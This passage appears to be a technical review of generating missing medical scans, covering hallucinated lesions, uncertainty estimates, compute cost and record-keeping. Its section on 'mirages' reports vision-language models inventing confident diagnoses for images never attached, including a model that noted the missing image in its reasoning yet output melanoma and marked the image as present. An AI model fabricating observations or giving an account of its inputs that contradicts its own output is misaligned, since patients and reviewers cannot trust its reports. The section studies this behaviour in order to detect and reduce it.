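| T1 only | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.962 |

They conclude that the generated scans keep the main diagnostic cues, even with only T1 available. However, these averages can hide errors in individual patients, as one of their examples shows. From the real scans, the first radiologist described a lesion of 49 × 22 mm with small areas of marked enhancement, and suggested a grade III tumour. When only the T1 scan was real and the others were generated, the same radiologist measured 36 × 19 mm, found no definite enhancement and suggested a low-grade glioma. The similarity score has the same weakness as PSNR, because one wrong statement about enhancement hardly lowers it if most other statements match.

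The second radiologist's diagnoses agreed slightly better with the originals when fewer scans were real. Chance variation probably explains this, but its size can't be estimated without repeat readings of the real scans. The first radiologist recognised 75% of low-grade gliomas with three real scans and 50% with one, which may be a difference of only one or two patients.

The study also provides little evidence about invented tumours, because every patient had a glioma. It does not test the network on scans from a new hospital either, since all four datasets contributed to training and the network would not have learned an identifying number for a new dataset. The reports are good evidence that radiologists can still recognise the main features of a known glioma, but not that the generated scans are safe for diagnosis.

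### Can a model use a scan that a doctor should not read?

Cohen and colleagues advise against showing translated images to doctors, but do not discourage using them to train classifiers or segmenters. One argument for this distinction is that a doctor may assume a bright spot is real, while a model can learn how reliable generated spots are.

The spot example shows when this argument works. Suppose the correct diagnosis depends only on whether the patient really has the spot. A frozen model treats every generated spot as real and is wrong for 42% of patients. A model retrained on generated scans, with an indicator that marks them as generated, learns to ignore the spot because it is uninformative, so a false spot does no harm. This model predicts a 30% chance for every patient and, if it must answer yes or no, is wrong for 30% of them.

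Generated scans are therefore riskier to give to a frozen model than to a doctor, who can at least be warned that they are generated. The CoPeDiT comparison is consistent with this, since generated scans helped a retrained segmenter more than a frozen one.

Generated scans may be more suitable for measuring groups than individual patients. Moya-Sáez and colleagues describe a study by Preetha and colleagues of 2,061 glioblastoma patients from 230 institutions, in which a segmenter measured tumours using generated contrast scans. The median tumour volume was 7% too small, but the median time to progression was 4.2 months, compared with 4.3 using real scans. The segmenter also received three real sequences, which may have hidden some of the generator's errors.

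Good agreement for a group does not imply good agreement for each patient. In the spot example, the faithful sampler reproduces the group's 30% rate exactly but is wrong about 42% of the patients, because it invents as many spots as it erases. Those errors might be acceptable in a clinical trial, but not when deciding how to treat one patient.

Using generated images only as training data also carries a risk. If translation removes a tumour but the image keeps its "tumour" label, the classifier learns from a false example. Developers can measure the damage by training one model with the generated images and one without, then testing both on real scans.

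In a hospital, a doctor usually sees the model's output, even if they don't see the generated scan. Granstedt and colleagues warn that a benign hallucination can become impactful when someone later uses it to decide on care. A tumour outline based on an invented rim looks like any other outline in the patient's record, so the record needs to list which input scans were generated.

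## Catching language models that describe inputs they never received

A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, can fill in a missing image even without a separate generator. When a user asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray but attached no image, it returned a structured radiology report with a finding of no acute abnormality. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call such answers mirages in *Mirage*, a study from Stanford University.

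When developers deliberately impute a missing modality, including with a pretrained image generator, they know it is missing. They can store the completion, mark it as generated and compare it with others. A mirage, in which a model describes an input it never received, involves no imputation step and leaves no generated scan to inspect. Its only trace is text that reads like a description of a real image. A mirage also differs from the more familiar kind of hallucination, in which a model misdescribes an input it received.

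### Questions about images that were never sent

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten questions in each of 20 categories such as radiology, handwriting and satellite views. They sent the questions without any images. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage.

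All the leading models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Teaching notes from the University of Virginia list rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. The invented details were specific but inconsistent. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

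An instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations, raised the rate at which models described missing images to between 90% and 100% for most models. Stating that the message had an attachment also raised it sharply. Models detected missing images more often in chat apps than through APIs, but mentioning an attachment largely removed this advantage. A pipeline that automatically adds such a line, even when the upload has failed, therefore makes a mirage more likely.

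In another test, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached when none was, and asked it for a description and a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five image types: skin moles, ECGs, brain MRI, chest X-rays and pathology images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the model named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Asking for a "final diagnosis" may have encouraged the model to name a disease.

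### Why training allows it

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to the training data, which normally pair every question with the right image. The training loss therefore doesn't constrain the model's answer when the image is missing, much as a segmenter trained on complete scans has learned nothing about a blank FLAIR. If the model fills this gap by averaging over images that its training made likely, it is in effect averaging predictions over many completions of an input in which only the question was observed. The result could be a reasonable estimate, but in a mirage the model presents it as an observation. The estimate may also be skewed, because people tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy. The averaging is an assumption, and Ahmed and colleagues don't show that it happens inside the network.

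Training may also do little to make a model use the image. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, under the standard loss, the best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model overall, and the difference is exactly the information about the answer that the image adds to the question. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" 95% of the time, the image can add at most 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if both answers are equally common.

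### High benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks and tested four models. On average, each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy. The table shows GPT-5.1's accuracy (%) on three of the benchmarks. B-Clean, in the last column, is the researchers' method for removing questions that models can answer without the image.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
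|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |

The share of accuracy that models keep without images overstates what they can infer from the text, because random guessing would score about a third as high as the models did with images on these three benchmarks. On VQA-RAD, another of the six, all questions are yes-or-no, so guessing gets half of them right. Still, GPT-5.1 scored far above chance without images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models tested and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average, so the questions evidently contained strong clues to their answers.

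When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The extra instruction may also have affected the model's answers in other ways, and they tested only one model. Still, the result means that asking a model to guess can underestimate how many benchmark questions it can answer from the text.

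### Diagnoses that depend on the patient description

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether a description of the patient changes the diagnosis a model invents. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole from an image that was not attached. The prompt either gave no personal details or described one of 12 patients, who were 32 or 65 years old, men or women, and white, Black or brown. Repeating each combination 100 times produced 11,700 responses.

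Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of responses and declined in the other 82%. The 18% is an average of very different rates, which work out from Vohra's paper at roughly 48% for GPT-5.4, 4% for Claude and under 1% for Gemini.

GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, from the missing chest X-ray in 77% of responses for young Black patients and about 30% for young brown patients. Claude never diagnosed a mole when the prompt gave no personal details, but it named melanoma in 94% of responses for a 65-year-old white man. Replacing "skin mole" with "skin lesion" made Claude decline every time but barely changed GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis.

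Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans and melanoma in older white people, so Vohra cannot tell whether the models reproduced medical statistics or a bias in their training data. Either way, 94% is far too high, since fewer than one in 10,000 moles become melanoma, according to Sapio. Moles photographed for a diagnosis are riskier than average, but not by nearly enough to justify that figure.

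The models had to answer in a fixed format that included a field for whether an image was present and a diagnosis field that they could leave empty. In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have counted these responses as refusals, while software that read only the diagnosis field would have recorded melanoma. Checking the image field would not have revealed that the image was missing, because Claude marked it as present in all 100 responses for this patient.

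### Why the rates are 60% in one study and 18% in the other

Phantom-0's questions cover subjects from birds to number plates and do not offer a way to decline. Vohra asked only for medical diagnoses, which models may decline to give for safety reasons, and let them leave the diagnosis blank. These differences would tend to lower Vohra's rate. However, Vohra also told the models that an image was attached, and telling models this raised the mirage rate in the Stanford tests.

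The studies also used different counting rules. In Phantom-0, any confident answer counted as a mirage, but responses that expressed any uncertainty were excluded. Vohra counted every response that gave a diagnosis, even if its reasoning acknowledged that the image was missing. The 18% therefore includes Claude's 62 contradictory responses, which Phantom-0's rules would have excluded. This difference raises Vohra's rate, so it can't explain why the rate is lower.

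Vohra also tested newer models, but with different prompts, so the lower rate is not good evidence that models had improved. Neither rate is an estimate of how often mirages happen in ordinary use, which also depends on how often inputs go missing.

### Newer models and attempts to fix the problem

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on chart questions with the images removed, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3. But GPT-5 was among the models that exceeded 60% on Phantom-0, so a low rate on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

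The improvement also didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 34% for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 54% with flexible output requirements and 89% with strict ones. Some strict prompts allowed only an integer as the answer, so a model couldn't follow them and also mention that a chart was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, the model with the most invented diagnoses in Vohra's study, was worse at seeking context when information might be missing.

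Anthropic also tests for content invented from missing inputs, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its Claude Mythos Preview results.

Developers have since released stronger models, such as the one described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *EarthRecord* (2026) tested recent models as agents that answer questions about satellite images, including 12 questions without enough evidence for an answer. With three attempts at each of these 12 questions, ten models declined at least 30 of 36 times, while Gemini 3 Flash declined only five times. The ten models' results are encouraging, but some models also declined too often. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 answerable questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

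*OneScene-Bench* (2026) removed the images from 1,300 questions, and three open models never refused to answer. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 about counting objects. A developer who had tested only the first two kinds would have greatly overestimated how reliably the model refuses when an image is missing.

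Ahmed and colleagues trained open models on each question with the right image and with three substitutes: a blank image, a wrong image of the same type and an unrelated image. They trained the models to decline when given a substitute. Across ten base models, this reduced the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, and eliminated mirages on blank images. However, over four training runs of one model, the model wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, depending on the run.

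### Checks for silent input loss

The most reliable check is made by the software that calls the model, independently of the model. This software should have a list of the inputs each case needs and stop if one is missing from the final request. It should check after any resizing or conversion, because those steps can also lose an image. It should also open each file, reject blank images, and compare the patient identifier and scan date with the record.

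The identifier matters because a wrong scan of the right type is hard to detect from its content. Most of the remaining mirages in Ahmed and colleagues' trained models involved such images. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to test whether an image matches the question before releasing an answer. This reduced mirage rates from 57–75% to 7.5%, but a chest X-ray from another patient could still match a general question about chest X-rays.

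If a case has to go ahead without an input, the prompt should state what is missing, which works like a missingness indicator. The output format should allow "cannot determine" as an answer. Software should also block any diagnosis that requires a missing image, checking its own record of what arrived rather than the model's image field.

Developers should also run the same queries with and without the input and compare the answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label likely mirages, but treats the label as indirect evidence. Matching answers don't prove that the model ignored the image, since it can answer "normal" both by reading a normal X-ray and by guessing. The comparison is therefore more informative over many cases with different correct answers. It also helps to word each question several ways, since a change as small as "mole" to "lesion" can reverse the result.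 Asadi and colleagues report that a heart-imaging system that made such comparisons before answering had no mirages, although its component models did.

A model's accuracy and whether it acknowledges the missing image need separate scores, because a model can answer correctly without mentioning that the image is missing, or mention it and still guess. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which ran 28 models with and without images, scores the two separately.

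Removing one input at a time can also show whether that input distorts a model's description of another. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, gave Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon photographs of patients, alone or with a chest X-ray suggesting an unrelated disease. The models invented significant findings in 25% to 37.5% of the photographs shown alone and in 45% to 57.5% of those shown with an X-ray. They received every image, so a software check for missing inputs would not have caught these errors.

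Finally, the test questions must require the image. B-Clean removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark in the table. This also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, about half of the questions would be removed even if the text contained no clues. Guesses from the text also tend to be wrong on the remaining questions, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the cleaned MicroVQA even with images.

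A simpler design pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, such as an X-ray with a fracture and one without. A model that ignores the images cannot average more than 50% on such pairs, even if the question's wording contains clues.

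## Limiting uncertainty and compute cost in deployment

A mirage does not show how much the answer depends on the invented input. A system that deliberately generates a missing input can measure this dependence by generating the input several times and comparing the predictions. Each generation takes computation, and with a slow generator the total time can be longer than a clinic can wait.

### Ten completions for two patients

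Statisticians call this procedure multiple imputation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hossain and Milani, 2025) describes it as filling in the missing values several times with random draws, analysing each completed dataset separately and pooling the results.

Suppose two patients are each missing a contrast-enhanced T1 scan. For each patient, a generator samples ten versions of the missing scan, and a classifier uses each version to predict the probability of a high-grade tumour. The numbers are invented.

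| Patient | Predictions from the ten completions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All between 90% and 94% | 92% | 1 point |
| B | Six of 90%, four of 10% | 58% | 39 points |

For patient A, the choice of completion hardly matters. For patient B, a system that drew only one completion would have reported 90% or 10%, depending on the random noise. The average of 58% is a better answer, and the spread shows that the missing scan could change the prediction.

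Suppose a third patient, C, gets 58% from every completion. The average is the same as for B, but the real scan would probably settle the question for B and not for C. PRIMO's per-case measure captures this difference.

Ten draws can miss plausible scans that would reverse the prediction. If such scans make up 10% of the plausible scans for patient A, ten draws would include none of them 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 50 draws, this would happen only 0.5% of the time.

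For a measured quantity, such as tumour volume, Rubin's rules combine two sources of variance:

T = W + (1 + 1/m) · B,

where m is the number of completions, W is the average variance of the estimate within one completion, and B is the variance between completions. If W is 4 ml² and B is 9 ml², ten completions give T = 4 + 1.1 × 9 = 13.9 ml², a standard deviation of 3.7 ml. Someone who treated a single completion as real data would report 2 ml.

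### What the spread misses

A generator's samples can agree with each other and still be wrong. If its training data contained no examples of a rare tumour, it may generate ten nearly identical scans without the tumour for a patient who has it. The spread between samples is then close to zero, and generating a hundred more would not change that. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* warns that poorly calibrated uncertainty can make hallucinations look like high-confidence features.

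The spread can understate or overstate uncertainty. According to *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026), diffusion models tend to understate it. *ARCO* (2026), a paper on generating images of blood vessels in the eye, adds that the spread of diffusion models may partly reproduce scanner noise, which has little to do with what the model doesn't know. An accurate generator also doesn't necessarily have a reliable spread. Hossain and Milani compared imputation methods on tabular data and found that SoftImpute was competitive in accuracy but often poorly calibrated, while MICE, an older statistical method, was more consistently calibrated.

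Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*, tested whether the spread reveals wrong anatomy. Their diffusion model turns a CT slice taken without contrast into one with contrast, which shows the channel of blood inside the aorta. It also outlines the channel, so they could score each result by its Dice overlap with an expert's outline. They compared six ways of estimating uncertainty on 1,316 slices from 20 patients, including one that changed only the random noise and others that changed the network itself, for example by switching off random parts of it (dropout) or training several networks.

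Four of the six methods detected severe failures (Dice below 0.65) with an AUROC above 0.9. One of the four changed only the noise, so developers may not need to train extra networks. The spread was much less useful among good images. Even with the best method, discarding the 95% of slices with the highest uncertainty raised the average Dice only from about 0.90 to about 0.93.

The researchers also tried using uncertainty to detect metal stents, which were absent from the training data, in scans from other hospitals. Five of the methods had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, a random slice with a stent has lower uncertainty than a random slice without one 15% of the time. Stents are also a fairly easy case because they are visible in the scan the generator receives. A tumour that leaves no trace in the observed inputs would not make the generator's output vary more than usual.

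Developers can check calibration on complete cases by hiding a modality and generating many completions for each patient. Among patients for whom about 60% of completions contain a bright spot, about 60% should have one on the real scan. However, *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* points out that a model can have correct coverage on average while ignoring the observed inputs. For example, a generator that gave every patient a random person's scan would pass this check because it would produce spots at the right overall rate. The earlier test of shuffling inputs between patients would detect this failure.

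### Deciding what to do with each case

The spread is useful only if it changes what happens next. A system can accept the prediction, obtain the real modality, fall back on a reduced-input model, or refer the case to a person. A reasonable set of rules is:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| The completions agree with one another and with the reduced-input model, and the observed inputs resemble the training data | Accept the prediction |
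| The completions disagree, and the real modality is available in time | Obtain it |
| The real modality is unavailable, or the reduced-input model did at least as well in validation | Use the reduced-input model |
| The observed inputs are unfamiliar, too few inputs remain, or the prediction is too uncertain to act on | Refer to a person |

If more than one row applies, the system should check the last one first, because none of the models is reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

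Comparing the predictions made from the completions with those of a reduced-input model can reveal some confident errors. The average prediction over the completions and the reduced-input prediction both estimate the same probability, so if the first is 92% and the second is 55%, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, since both models may have learned the same error from the same archive.

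When a hospital can afford the real modality for only some patients, *Cohort-Based Active Modality Acquisition* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) uses a generator to choose them. The generator draws several versions of the missing modality's features for each patient, and a classifier makes a prediction from each version. The patients whose predictions are expected to change most get the real modality first.

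The table compares this ranking with two simpler ones. Each score is the share of the possible AUROC gain that a ranking achieves, averaged over every budget from testing nobody to testing everybody.

| Task | AUROC without and with the modality | Expected change | Current uncertainty | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in video (MOSEI) | 0.650, 0.801 | 0.855 | 0.525 | 0.490 |
| Lupus, an autoimmune disease (UK Biobank) | 0.597, 0.721 | 0.641 | 0.365 | 0.528 |
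| Ten hospital diagnoses (Symile) | 0.592, 0.622 | 0.833 | 0.480 | 0.376 |

Ranking by expected change did best on all three tasks. In UK Biobank, where the costly modality was a set of blood protein measurements, choosing the patients with the most uncertain predictions did worse than choosing at random. This can happen when, as with Patient C, a prediction is very uncertain but the missing modality could not change it.

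The results are somewhat biased in favour of acquisition because Rheude and colleagues excluded cross-validation splits in which the extra modality lowered performance. They also simulated the missing data in every dataset except UK Biobank. This is still an attractive use of a generator. A bad completion can send the wrong patient for a test, but it can't add a false lesion to the diagnosis because the final prediction never depends on a generated input.

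### A two-tier design for colorectal cancer

*Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI* (Hou, Moraros and colleagues, 2026) proposes to save computation by using diffusion only for uncertain or high-risk cases. In the first tier, a learned placeholder and a missingness indicator stand in for each absent modality, and a small network estimates its features. The network runs several times with dropout, and the variance of its estimates serves as the measure of uncertainty. The case goes to a diffusion model in the second tier if the variance exceeds a threshold or the decision is high-risk, such as cancer staging.

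They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of uncertainty among cases with complete data. This helps control how many cases go to the second tier, but it does not measure how many of the accepted predictions are wrong. Predictions for patients who actually lack a modality may also be more uncertain overall, in which case far more than 5% of these patients would exceed the threshold.

So far, Hou and colleagues have tested only components of the first tier. They predicted survival in 1,679 colorectal cancer patients from four centres, using tissue slides, radiology and clinical reports. The C-index, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.812 for the full model and 0.711 when zeros replaced the learned placeholders. It was 0.768 without the missingness indicator and 0.793 without randomly dropping modalities during training. These scores are listed under a single cohort, FUSCC, so they may not cover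 all four centres.

The 10.1-point gain is evidence for learned placeholders, which need no generator. The routing and the diffusion model did not contribute to it, though Hou and colleagues expect both to help and are testing them on brain, heart and CT–MRI data.

The information limit is a reason to doubt the second tier in particular. If a case is uncertain because the observed inputs don't determine the answer, a diffusion model will produce a more detailed guess from the same information. It could help if the small network had used the inputs poorly. But when the system flags a high-risk decision as uncertain, obtaining the real scan or asking a specialist seems better than running a larger model. Hou and colleagues do say that the system should ideally abstain when nearly every modality is missing.

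### Adapting to uncertainty during inference

Uncertainty can also control how much a model relies on generated features, region by region. Liu and colleagues, a different group from the developers of CoPeDiT, published such a method in June 2026 for tumour segmentation without contrast T1. A small network generates the features of the missing scan from T1, T2 and FLAIR. It runs ten times with dropout, which gives a mean and a variance σ² at each location. The model then multiplies the mean by a weight,

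A = 1 / (1 + exp(α · σ² + β)),

where training sets α and β. With α = 10 and β = −2, for example, a location with no variance gets a weight of 0.88, and one with a variance of 0.5 gets 0.05. Uncertain features therefore contribute little to the segmentation.

The model also adapts to each patient through a few small updates to the scale and offset of its normalisation layers, chosen to make its segmentation more confident. All other weights stay fixed.

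| Version | Average Dice (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline segmenter | 83.35 |
| Plus generated features | 86.87 |
| Plus weighting by uncertainty | 88.73 |
| Plus adaptation to each patient | 89.20 |

Weighting by uncertainty added 1.9 points. The full method took 2.85 seconds per scan, compared with 0.48 for the baseline. Average Dice rose from 88.52% with three runs to 89.20% with ten, but only to 89.28% with fifty, which took 10.5 seconds.

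These scores are surprisingly high for segmentation without contrast T1. The full method reaches 88.2% for enhancing tumour, slightly more than D3Seg scored with the real contrast scan. Even the paper's baseline reaches 80.5%, far above D3Seg's score without that scan. The paper describes the baselines as trained on all four sequences in one place and on only the three available ones in another. If they were trained on all four, part of the gain could come from testing them on input unlike their training data. The results need replication before anyone relies on their size.

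The method would also be a poor basis for routing cases. Its training loss penalises variance between runs, which can make the generator look more certain than it is. The adaptation step then pushes the segmentation towards confident answers, even for a patient like B, whose real scan could plausibly show either result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this step could in theory erase a very small lesion, although they did not observe this. Developers who want to route cases should measure the spread between runs before the adaptation step and check whether it is well calibrated.

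### Counting network passes

The cost of generation is easy to estimate:

network passes = sampling steps × passes per step × completions.

A diffusion model with 1,000 steps and one pass per step needs 10,000 passes to produce ten completions. A translation network takes one pass but produces only one completion. Ou and colleagues used 400 samples of ten steps each, or 4,000 passes, which took 42 to 55 seconds per test case.

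Tur and colleagues compared their flow-matching model, WFM, with the diffusion model cWDM and a 3D version of pix2pix. They measured generation time per brain scan on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU.

| Generator | Networks for four sequences | Passes | Seconds | Average PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cWDM | 4 | 1,000 | 160 | 28.4 |
| WFM, one pass | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 26.7 |
| WFM, four passes | 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 26.8 |
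| 3D pix2pix | 1 | 1 | 0.098 | 24.4 |

WFM is 250 to 1,000 times faster than cWDM. Their PSNRs are not directly comparable, but WFM's lead over pix2pix is more convincing because Tur and colleagues trained pix2pix themselves.

They did not test WFM on segmentation. Fischer, Riabets and colleagues (2026) did so in *MRIComp4Flow*, although they mainly studied whether WFM can learn from compressed scans. They ran a leading tumour segmenter on both generated and real scans and compared the outlines. Dice between the two sets was 0.814 for the whole tumour but only 0.238 for the tumour core.

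Generation itself is a more likely cause of the poor result on the core than compression, which Fischer and colleagues blame. These scores come from their mildest compression setting, which left the training scans practically unchanged by their own measurements. Segmentation scores for a model trained on uncompressed scans would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report any. The segmenter also appears to have received only generated sequences, which is a much harder test than replacing one of four. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose WFM for its speed and PSNR alone.

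WFM's faster method also gives up uncertainty estimates, because it produces the same completion every time. A flow-matching model that starts from noise may be a compromise. With 20 steps and two passes per step, as in MOSAIC-Flow, ten completions need 400 passes. At WFM's 0.16 seconds per pass, they would take about a minute, compared with 27 minutes for cWDM.

If a hospital has 50 incomplete cases a day, generating ten cWDM completions for each case would occupy one A100 for 22 hours. Running a reduced-input model first and generating completions for only the 10% of cases that need them would cut this to about two hours. The downstream model must also run on every completion. At 0.48 seconds per run, the speed of Liu and colleagues' baseline, ten runs take about five seconds, so segmentation can take longer than generation if the generator is fast.

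### Memory, training and revalidation

Both cWDM and WFM need about 12 GB of GPU memory per pass, most of which holds the intermediate results for a large 3D scan. The number of networks has little effect on memory use because only one runs at a time, and its 82 million parameters take up about 0.3 GB at standard precision. A 16 GB GPU has room for only one pass at a time, so it would have to produce ten completions one after another. Several GPUs could produce them in parallel, but the steps within each completion would still have to run in sequence.

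Sharing one network across sequences saves more during development, since cWDM requires developers to train, store and update four networks. Compressing the training data can also reduce storage. Fischer and colleagues cut their training set from 40.37 to 3.13 GB, and the average PSNR of the generated scans stayed at about 27 decibels. Given the segmentation scores, developers should check small tumour regions before adopting compression.

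Revalidation may well cost more than computation. A new scanner can change the generator's inputs, and an updated segmenter may respond differently to generated scans. After either change, developers need to retest the generator and segmenter together for each combination of missing inputs that the system accepts. They can reuse complete cases by hiding different sequences, but experts may have to review the new outputs. A reduced-input model also needs retesting, but it has no generated scans to review, which is another reason to prefer it when the two approaches score about the same.

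### What a deployed system should record

Granstedt and colleagues also warn that AI outputs can make medical databases unsuitable for training future models. Their paper is research by regulatory staff, not a set of requirements, but it supports keeping generated data clearly marked and apart from real data. For each case with a generated input, the record should contain:

- a mark on the generated file itself, and on any outline or measurement derived from it, so that the warning survives copying;
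- the inputs that were available and the reason for the absence, if known;
- the versions of the generator and the downstream model, and the random seeds, so that staff can reproduce the result;
- the prediction from each completion, the reduced-input prediction and the action taken.

Generated files should have their own storage area, which training software excludes by default. Otherwise, a later generator could train on lesions that an earlier one hallucinated as if they were real.

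Monitoring should start with how often each modality is missing, by hospital and scanner. Suppose a hospital does 250 brain scans a month and 4% normally lack FLAIR. It would then expect about 10 scans without FLAIR each month, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 25 lack it one month, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The cause could be a changed protocol, a broken file transfer or a different mix of patients, and each could affect the generator differently.

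Staff can check for data shift by comparing the intensities and features of incoming scans with those in the training data, and by tracking the share of uncertain cases. These checks don't require the missing scan, but they can't show whether the generated one is right. For a better test, staff can select some new patients with every modality each month, hide one modality, run the generator, and compare the generated scan and the final prediction with those from the real data. This test may still overestimate accuracy for patients who lack the modality.

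If doctors come to trust generated contrast scans and order fewer real ones, the hospital loses the data it needs to keep testing whether the generator has gotten worse. It can prevent this by continuing to acquire real scans for a random sample of patients who can safely have them.

### Synthetic CT for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy planners need the electron density of tissue to calculate a radiation dose, and they can get it from CT but not from MRI. MRI shows soft tissue better, so generating the CT from MRI could spare patients a second scan and avoid errors in aligning the two scans.

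Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues (2026), in *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy*, report on a competition with 890 pairs of MRI and CT scans from five European university medical centres. The scans covered the head and neck, chest and abdomen. The researchers compared radiation doses calculated on the synthetic and real CT, counting the points that agreed within a combined tolerance of 2% in dose and 2 mm in position. For the best entries, more than 98% of points passed with photon (X-ray) beams, but only about 85% with proton beams.

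Most remaining errors were at the edges of bone and air. These errors affect protons more because the effect carries along the beam's path. Image similarity was only moderately correlated with dose accuracy, so a developer who chose a generator by PSNR could again choose the wrong one.

The photon results are encouraging, and this task avoids some of the problems with contrast T1. Small density errors matter only as far as they change the dose, and the planner can measure that change whenever a real CT is available. But the competition tested only accuracy. The researchers optimised the treatment plans on the real CT, which a hospital working from MRI alone would not have. With clinical use in mind, Rogowski and colleagues allowed each entry up to 20 minutes per case on a GPU with 16 GB of memory. Ten completions from a model as slow as cWDM would exceed that time limit even on the A100.

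Uncertainty estimates can help here too. *A digital-twin framework for forecasting treatment-day imaging with contour uncertainty* (2026) describes earlier work in which uncertainty maps from dropout and ensembles correlated with errors in CT values and proton range. It also cites a review of uncertainty methods in radiotherapy that found no standard for reporting them. *TotalSynth* (2026) describes a generator for several body regions that uses five networks, but notes that their disagreement captures only part of the model's uncertainty. It still lists rare anatomy and metal implants as likely problems, and recommends quality checks specific to each clinical task.
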